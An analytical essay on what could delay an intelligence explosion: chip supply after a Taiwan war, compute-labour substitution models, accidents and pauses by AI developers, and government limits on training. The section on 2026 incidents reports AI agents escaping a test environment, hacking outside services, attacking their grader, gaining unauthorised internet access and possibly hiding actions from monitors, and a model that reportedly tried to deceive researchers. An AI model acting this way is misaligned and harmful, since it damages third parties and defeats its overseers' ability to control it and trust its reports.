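A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the chip supply at once. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. In a survey published in February 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 65% of the strategists who answered agreed that China would try to do so within ten years. That figure is the share who agreed, not the probability of an invasion. Public forecasting sites have usually implied a risk of invasion of a few per cent a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for wars of every kind that would delay AI is equivalent to about 1.8% a year. At 1% a year, the chance of a war within five years is 5%, and at 3% it is 14%.

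The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2022, with the rest in South Korea. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC. TSMC now makes some Nvidia chips in Arizona, but in 2025 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

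Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10% of world output in its first year and a blockade about 5%, but either could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production quickly, because the island imports more than 95% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for generating electricity. If the factories were left intact, production might restart within months of the blockade ending. Chinese developers would probably lose less than American ones, since export controls already limit their access to the best chips and Chinese factories make many of the chips they use.

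If a war destroyed the factories, replacing them would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even with its Taiwanese engineers available to help. ASML sells fewer than 50 EUV machines a year, so replacing 150 destroyed in the war would take more than three years of its entire output.

Developers elsewhere would keep the chips they had already installed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old at any time, so most of it would have years of use left. Faults that Meta recorded while training Llama 3 imply that roughly 9% of chips develop a fault each year. If nobody could repair or replace them, 69% would still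 be working after four years.

Suppose a war removes 80% of chip production for four years, and the remaining factories keep producing at their old rate. When the stock of computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, production at any moment is adding ln(3.3), or about 1.2, times the existing stock per year. The remaining fifth of production would add about 0.24 times the original stock each year, so the stock would almost double in four years, ignoring failures. On the old trend it would have doubled in about seven months, so by this rough calculation the war would set the growth of computing capacity back by about 3.4 years.

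AI would be delayed just as long if its progress depended only on the number of chips. But developers could still improve their software during those years, and automated researchers might do this much faster than people.

### How far labour can replace compute

AI research uses both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If automated researchers could get by with fewer experiments, a fixed stock of chips would matter less. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this production function:

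*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, meaning the speed at which AI software improves. *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is research labour, whether human or automated, and *a* is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a maximum of *a*^(1/ρ) × *K*, however many researchers there are.

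Suppose *a* = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and unlimited labour raises output to 0.5^(−1), or 2. If σ = 0.9, then ρ = −1/9 and the maximum is 0.5^(−9), or 512. The table shows how quickly output approaches each maximum while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
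| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No maximum |

At σ = 0.9, a million times as much labour still gives less than a fifth of the maximum, so a developer would feel the shortage of compute long before reaching it.

The weight *a* also matters. If developers divide their spending efficiently, *a* is compute's share of the research budget at the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This suggests that *a* could be nearer two-thirds than a half, although training costs aren't quite the same as a research budget. If *a* were two-thirds, the maximum would be 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and only 38 at σ = 0.9.

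These limits would cap the speed of research without stopping it. But if each new idea is harder to find than the last, research at a constant speed brings smaller and smaller proportional gains, and the acceleration ends.

### Evidence from four AI developers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, researchers' pay rose while the price of computation fell steeply. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee in response.

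One calculation put the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. An intelligence explosion would then be possible even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need "near-frontier" experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. As training runs grew, each such experiment needed more compute, so its cost rose faster than pay even though computation became cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

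The two results have opposite implications for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at the rate

θ*A*^φ*F*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort from a production function like the one above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects the next advance, and λ shows how much extra effort helps. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute limits *F*, so φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then accelerate explosively even with a constant number of human researchers.

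The data are too weak to show which version is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, though the definitions may differ. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing one could distort both results, especially the one based on near-frontier experiments.

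Even the more optimistic result depends on how one measures prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of compute differently, the estimate from the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one is below 1, although close enough that the true value could be above it. Both also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

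### The case for a software-only explosion

Some researchers think AI could improve explosively through software alone. The most detailed reply to the compute objection is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson was responding to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. He calculates that a value close to that would limit AI research to about six times its current speed.

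Davidson doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

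Estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, possibly because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take decades to reorganise in this way, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

He also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that developers can run more of them on the same chips as algorithms become more efficient. Researchers could also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones. He considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. The world can run fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He says that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but it did not.

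This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a world without new chips, because training runs were growing throughout those ten years. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster at large scale than at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be useful only to developers with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

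*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more compute. But they also suggest a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped.

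Data, like chips, might run short. Forethought argues in response that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so an explosion driven by software progress would not need ever more data.

Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. The production function gives slightly less support to that conclusion. With *a* = 0.5 and 1,000 times as much labour, research would go about 10 times faster at σ = 0.83 and 32 times faster at σ = 1. That threefold difference is substantial, but even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary.

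Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Its definition is demanding, requiring effective training compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, about the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A slower explosion could still lead to superintelligence within a few years.

### Whether improvements pay for the next ones

Even if compute doesn't get in the way, acceleration continues only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues write this condition as a product that must exceed 1:

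return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, and put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. The remaining factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

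Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

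Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines what happens as AI takes over more research tasks while chips and human staff stay fixed. He finds that AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to become able to do more of the tasks, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will slow the research. It also has to do each task with less compute. Otherwise, developers will have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers will not grow.

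For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires both figures to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is only just high enough. In simulations that allow for errors in the data, both figures exceed 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which the sceptics worry would be in short supply, so it can't show that a fixed supply of chips would be enough for an explosion.

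The two papers are compatible, because AI's current contribution could be too small to sustain an acceleration even if a larger contribution later would be enough. If so, losing Taiwan's factories this year would delay an explosion more than losing them after AI had automated most research.

### A floor on time and a ceiling on capability

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) separates two limits on an explosion that have different effects. He uses "generation time" for the time AI takes to complete one cycle of self-improvement. This might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better training method, or decades for a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks AI could shorten many of these times but could hardly reduce them to zero.

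Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 20% more capable. With two rounds a year, capability grows 1.44-fold annually. If automation shortens each round to one month, capability grows about 8.9-fold a year (1.2^12). The growth rate rises while the rounds are getting shorter. If they can't get shorter than a month, capability keeps growing about 8.9-fold a year, but the growth rate stops rising.

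A ceiling on capability would end the growth, because each round would add less as AI approached it. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of intelligence itself, the best that current kinds of chip and algorithm can do, and gaps in the training data. He expects that an explosion might reach the minimum generation time first and a ceiling later.

A shortage of chips could contribute to both limits. Developers with fewer chips need longer to train each new model, which lengthens the generation time. A fixed stock of chips also limits what even the best algorithm can achieve.

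The philosopher David Thorstad is more doubtful that growth would get far. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hardest parts of a system to improve hold back the rest, and that growth will run into physical limits such as transistor size and energy supply. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of the first problem. If two necessary processes each use half of a developer's compute, and AI improves only one, the developer can at most double its overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

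The physical limits Thorstad describes surely exist, but an explosion in Chalmers's sense only has to reach AI++, and nobody knows whether these limits lie above or below that level.

If intelligence itself had a ceiling below AI++, Chalmers's third premise would be false, and more chip factories would not help. If AI++ were possible but needed more chips than the world had, progress would stall only until someone made them. After a war over Taiwan, that might take several years. AI systems already more capable than people could help design the new factories and chips, but builders would still have to put up the factories and ASML would have to make the lithography machines.

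## Whether AI accidents and public backlash lead to halts

A developer with all the chips and electricity it needs might still stop work after an accident. Unlike a nuclear war, a small accident leaves the data centres and staff in place, so it can cause a halt only by changing people's decisions. In 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Their developers' responses are the best evidence so far on whether such accidents lead to halts.

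### From an accident to a halt

For an accident to delay an intelligence explosion, five things have to happen in turn:

1. An AI system does visible harm, or comes close to it.
2. Someone establishes that AI was responsible.
3. The public or officials become alarmed.
4. Someone with authority, such as a chief executive, a regulator or a legislature, decides to stop some of the work.
5. The halt covers enough of the work, and lasts long enough, to matter.

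Any step between an AI accident and a halt to AI research can fail. Investigators may mistake an AI system's attack for the work of human hackers. People who do blame AI may conclude that one company was careless and that the others can carry on. A chief executive may be alarmed but more afraid of falling behind competitors. A halt may apply only to public releases while research continues.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that investigators trace 80% of accidents to AI, 60% of those cause serious alarm, 30% of the alarms lead to a halt, and 10% of the halts cover every leading developer for at least a year. Then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1.4%, of accidents lead to such a halt. If earlier accidents don't affect the response to later ones, the chance of at least one such halt after ten accidents is 1 − 0.986^10, or about 13%. In practice, alarm might build up from one accident to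 the next, or people might get used to accidents.

### What the agents did in 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the incident that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

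More cases came to light in the autumn. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, describes how OpenAI agents found digital keys to data at the US Department of Education but retrieved only public information. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

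Some of those organisations may not have known about the activity until OpenAI told them. Outsiders can struggle to identify an AI attacker. The evaluation group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Teknisk Ukeblad reported it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. So the second step of the chain depends heavily on the developer's records and its willingness to publish what they contain.

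At the third step, the incidents alarmed people in the industry more than their direct effects would suggest. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought dismissing it would be a mistake. He thought that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To share this worry, the public would have to be alarmed by an accident it has not seen.

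### What the developers stopped

The developers themselves decided to pause, but under pressure from politicians and outside experts, so the pauses fall somewhere between motivational and situational defeaters.

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic's latest delay concerns pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge collection of data.

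| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Length | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Over |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Anthropic has since released new models |
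| Late September | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanent for that model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

The August measures had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Some of the slowdown might therefore have happened without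 an accident. OpenAI kept smaller training runs and evaluations going throughout, and wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic described its own pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that such changes were a good first step, but that he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

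Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When the accidents came to light five months later, the company that had made the best-known promise to pause was free to decide case by case.

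OpenAI's September pause bears most directly on an intelligence explosion because it covered the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as their training. For 11 days, OpenAI largely stopped using its best models to help build the next ones. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the research model that had reached the internet, although early news reports had connected it with the government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents in its security tests then found previously unknown flaws, which it fixed before resuming.

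Anthropic did not stop at the same time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's pause.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also delayed OpenAI only briefly, and OpenAI considered the replacement more relevant to an intelligence explosion than any model it had sold before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at describing its work to them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first public model that OpenAI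 rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development.

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research. Anthropic has tried to address this with a new rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Of the items in the table, only Anthropic's postponed pretraining run was still on hold in early December. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is unhappy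 with its progress on security. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, so the delay is weak evidence that accidents lead to halts. However, his September essay had cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down.

The techtrenches.dev newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The author still believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. That wait of about four months was longer than any completed pause in the table and began before the July attack.

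### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses would have delayed the company by 25 days if they had stopped all its progress. The actual delay could be shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because rebuilding its research systems to a stricter security standard caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays". OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

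Even a permanent overhead like that would cause only a limited delay. If all of a developer's computation needed such monitoring, the developer would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same work. If its computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate given earlier for the whole world, it would make up the difference in ln(1.2)/ln(3.3) years, or about eight weeks.

Repeated pauses would cause a longer delay. OpenAI expects to need more of them as its technology develops and new problems appear, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. A developer that paused all its work for two weeks, four times a year, would lose eight weeks out of 52, so a project that would otherwise take three years would take about three and a half. That delay would be significant, but much shorter than the one a war over Taiwan might cause. The 2026 pauses were also too short to prevent rapid progress that year. In November,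 after Anthropic's summer pauses, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically.

### Support for a halt and the votes behind it

A government is more likely to impose a longer halt if voters demand one. For years, most Americans polled have said they would like AI development to slow down, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
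|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

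Gallup's 80% is the largest figure but the weakest evidence of support for a halt, since people can want safety rules without wanting AI development to stop. The Future of Life Institute's question is more relevant to a halt, but its 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI and organised the best-known open letter calling for a pause.

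All three polls were taken before the July attack, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question before and after the attack. CBS News and the *New York Times* did this for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, a few weeks after the accident. That is a large drop for an accident with no known deaths, although nearly half the public still approved.

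Voters may also support a halt without making it a priority. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, they mostly mentioned the government, immigration and the economy, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. A politician who ignores a policy that 64% of people support loses few votes if almost none of those people base their vote on it. Opponents with a lot of money at stake may care much more. An accident could change this by making AI a higher priority for voters, even if the share who favour a halt barely changed. So could backlash unrelated to safety, such as anger about lost jobs or the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

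### Three halts in earlier technologies

In three comparable cases from nuclear power and genetic research, people stopped some of the work, but the accident or alarm was only part of the reason.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New US operating licences; later, new reactor orders | Almost a year for licences; about 30 years for orders | Slower growth in demand, high interest rates, rising construction costs |
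| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms | About seven months | A small field of scientists who mostly relied on public money |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | US funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Just over three years | A dispute over the research that had begun in 2011 |

Three Mile Island is the best example of an accident followed by a lasting halt. In March 1979, one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors partly melted down and released a small amount of radioactive material. Regulators issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and the undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. American utilities did not order another reactor until 2008.

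But the orders had nearly stopped before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they had already cancelled dozens. Electricity demand had grown much more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and inflation and high interest rates had made reactors more expensive to build. The accident made matters worse, because regulators demanded costly changes and the public became more hostile. But it didn't stop construction already under way, and the number of operating reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

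The halt to recombinant DNA research began without an accident. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk, though a few kinds of experiment remained off limits. The public became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

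Asilomar worked partly because the scientists knew one another, depended on the same public funders, and had little commercial reason to go first. AI developers in 2026 are in almost the opposite position.

In 2014, after several laboratory accidents that summer, the US government paused funding for research that made viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them. Government staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents involved the paused research, but scientists had been arguing about it for three years, and the accidents gave its opponents an opportunity to push for a pause. Of the 21 projects affected, ten received exemptions before the government lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause did not cover research that other countries or private funders paid for. In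 May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, the US government again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

### Whether a worse accident would bring a longer halt

The AI accidents of 2026 killed nobody, so the short pauses that followed may be a poor guide to the response to a serious one. Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash killed 189 people in October 2018. When a second crash killed another 157 five months later, they grounded the aircraft, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again for about 21 months. Alarm can build up over repeated accidents, so AI agents that took down a hospital network twice might provoke a much stronger reaction than the Hugging Face attack did.

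An AI accident has already helped to end one company's robotaxi program. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then stopped driverless operations throughout the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the program. It had already cost billions of dollars and was still losing money, which made it easier to abandon. All five steps of the chain happened, but only Cruise stopped, while its rival Waymo expanded.

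Brief pauses may also make later accidents seem more routine. Each time OpenAI finds a problem, stops for a week or two, fixes it and resumes, the public gets some reason to think the next problem is manageable too. The public could be right, if the repairs work, or could simply have become used to the pauses.

An accident could also speed up AI development, especially by armed forces. Agents that accidentally break into a technology company's systems demonstrate a capability that a military might want to use deliberately. After the July attack, Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to improve safeguards and to prepare for similar developments outside the company. He was talking about defence, but a general who fears a rival's AI could use the same reasoning to ask for more powerful systems. Militaries have seldom given up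 a valuable weapon because of an accident. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air but kept hydrogen bombs in its arsenal.

The heads of the companies involved want to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe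 will take many years. His argument that people should do this does not imply that an accident would persuade them to.

A visible accident seems likely to make the developer responsible pause for days or months, and much less likely to halt the whole industry for several years. The strongest counterexample is Three Mile Island, but that accident happened when the nuclear industry was already losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, are attracting a lot of investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. With that much money behind AI development, a halt would probably last only if someone kept enforcing it. If investors lost confidence for other reasons, an accident of the same size could do the industry far more damage.

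The speed of the response also matters. A developer can stop within hours, but the US government took about four months after the first laboratory accident of 2014 to pause funding, and it grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year, a government that took four months to halt development after an accident would lose a third of that time.

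## What governments could do to stop the work

The developers that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. A government can make a halt last longer because it can punish a company that resumes and hold that company's competitors to the same rule. Whether such a rule would stop an intelligence explosion depends on which part of the work it covers.

### Licences and market bans

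A licensing law would require a developer to get permission before training or selling a powerful model. A market ban takes effect later, keeping a finished model from customers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict access to general-purpose models, evaluate them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

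A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in annual sales would be $1.5 billion, about a third of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre by Asterisk's figures. A large developer could afford that. Losing its European customers might do it more harm, because sales help to pay for chips.

Neither penalty applies to most research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU will not apply its rules while a company is testing a model. They would apply if the model escaped and affected the European market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the rules don't cover models in testing at all. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a developer's own data centres, using automated researchers that the company never sells.

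Officials can easily notice a breach when the product is on public sale. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), on the first day of the ban the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps.

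Internal use is much harder for governments to see. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The EU has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

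### Limits on training, chips and data centres

Governments could reach work inside a company by limiting training itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, has drafted rules for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sorts training runs by their total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The last two columns below show how long a run of each size would take at 40% of maximum speed, first on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then on xAI's Colossus cluster as it was in March 2025.

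| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | 16 H100 chips | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over 5 years | Over 3.5 hours |

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed.

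Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, but this only gives its developer extra duties.

A limit on training would not stop developers from running the models they already had, including for research. It would also weaken as algorithms improved, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If the computation needed to reach a given level keeps falling threefold each year, then five years from now a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

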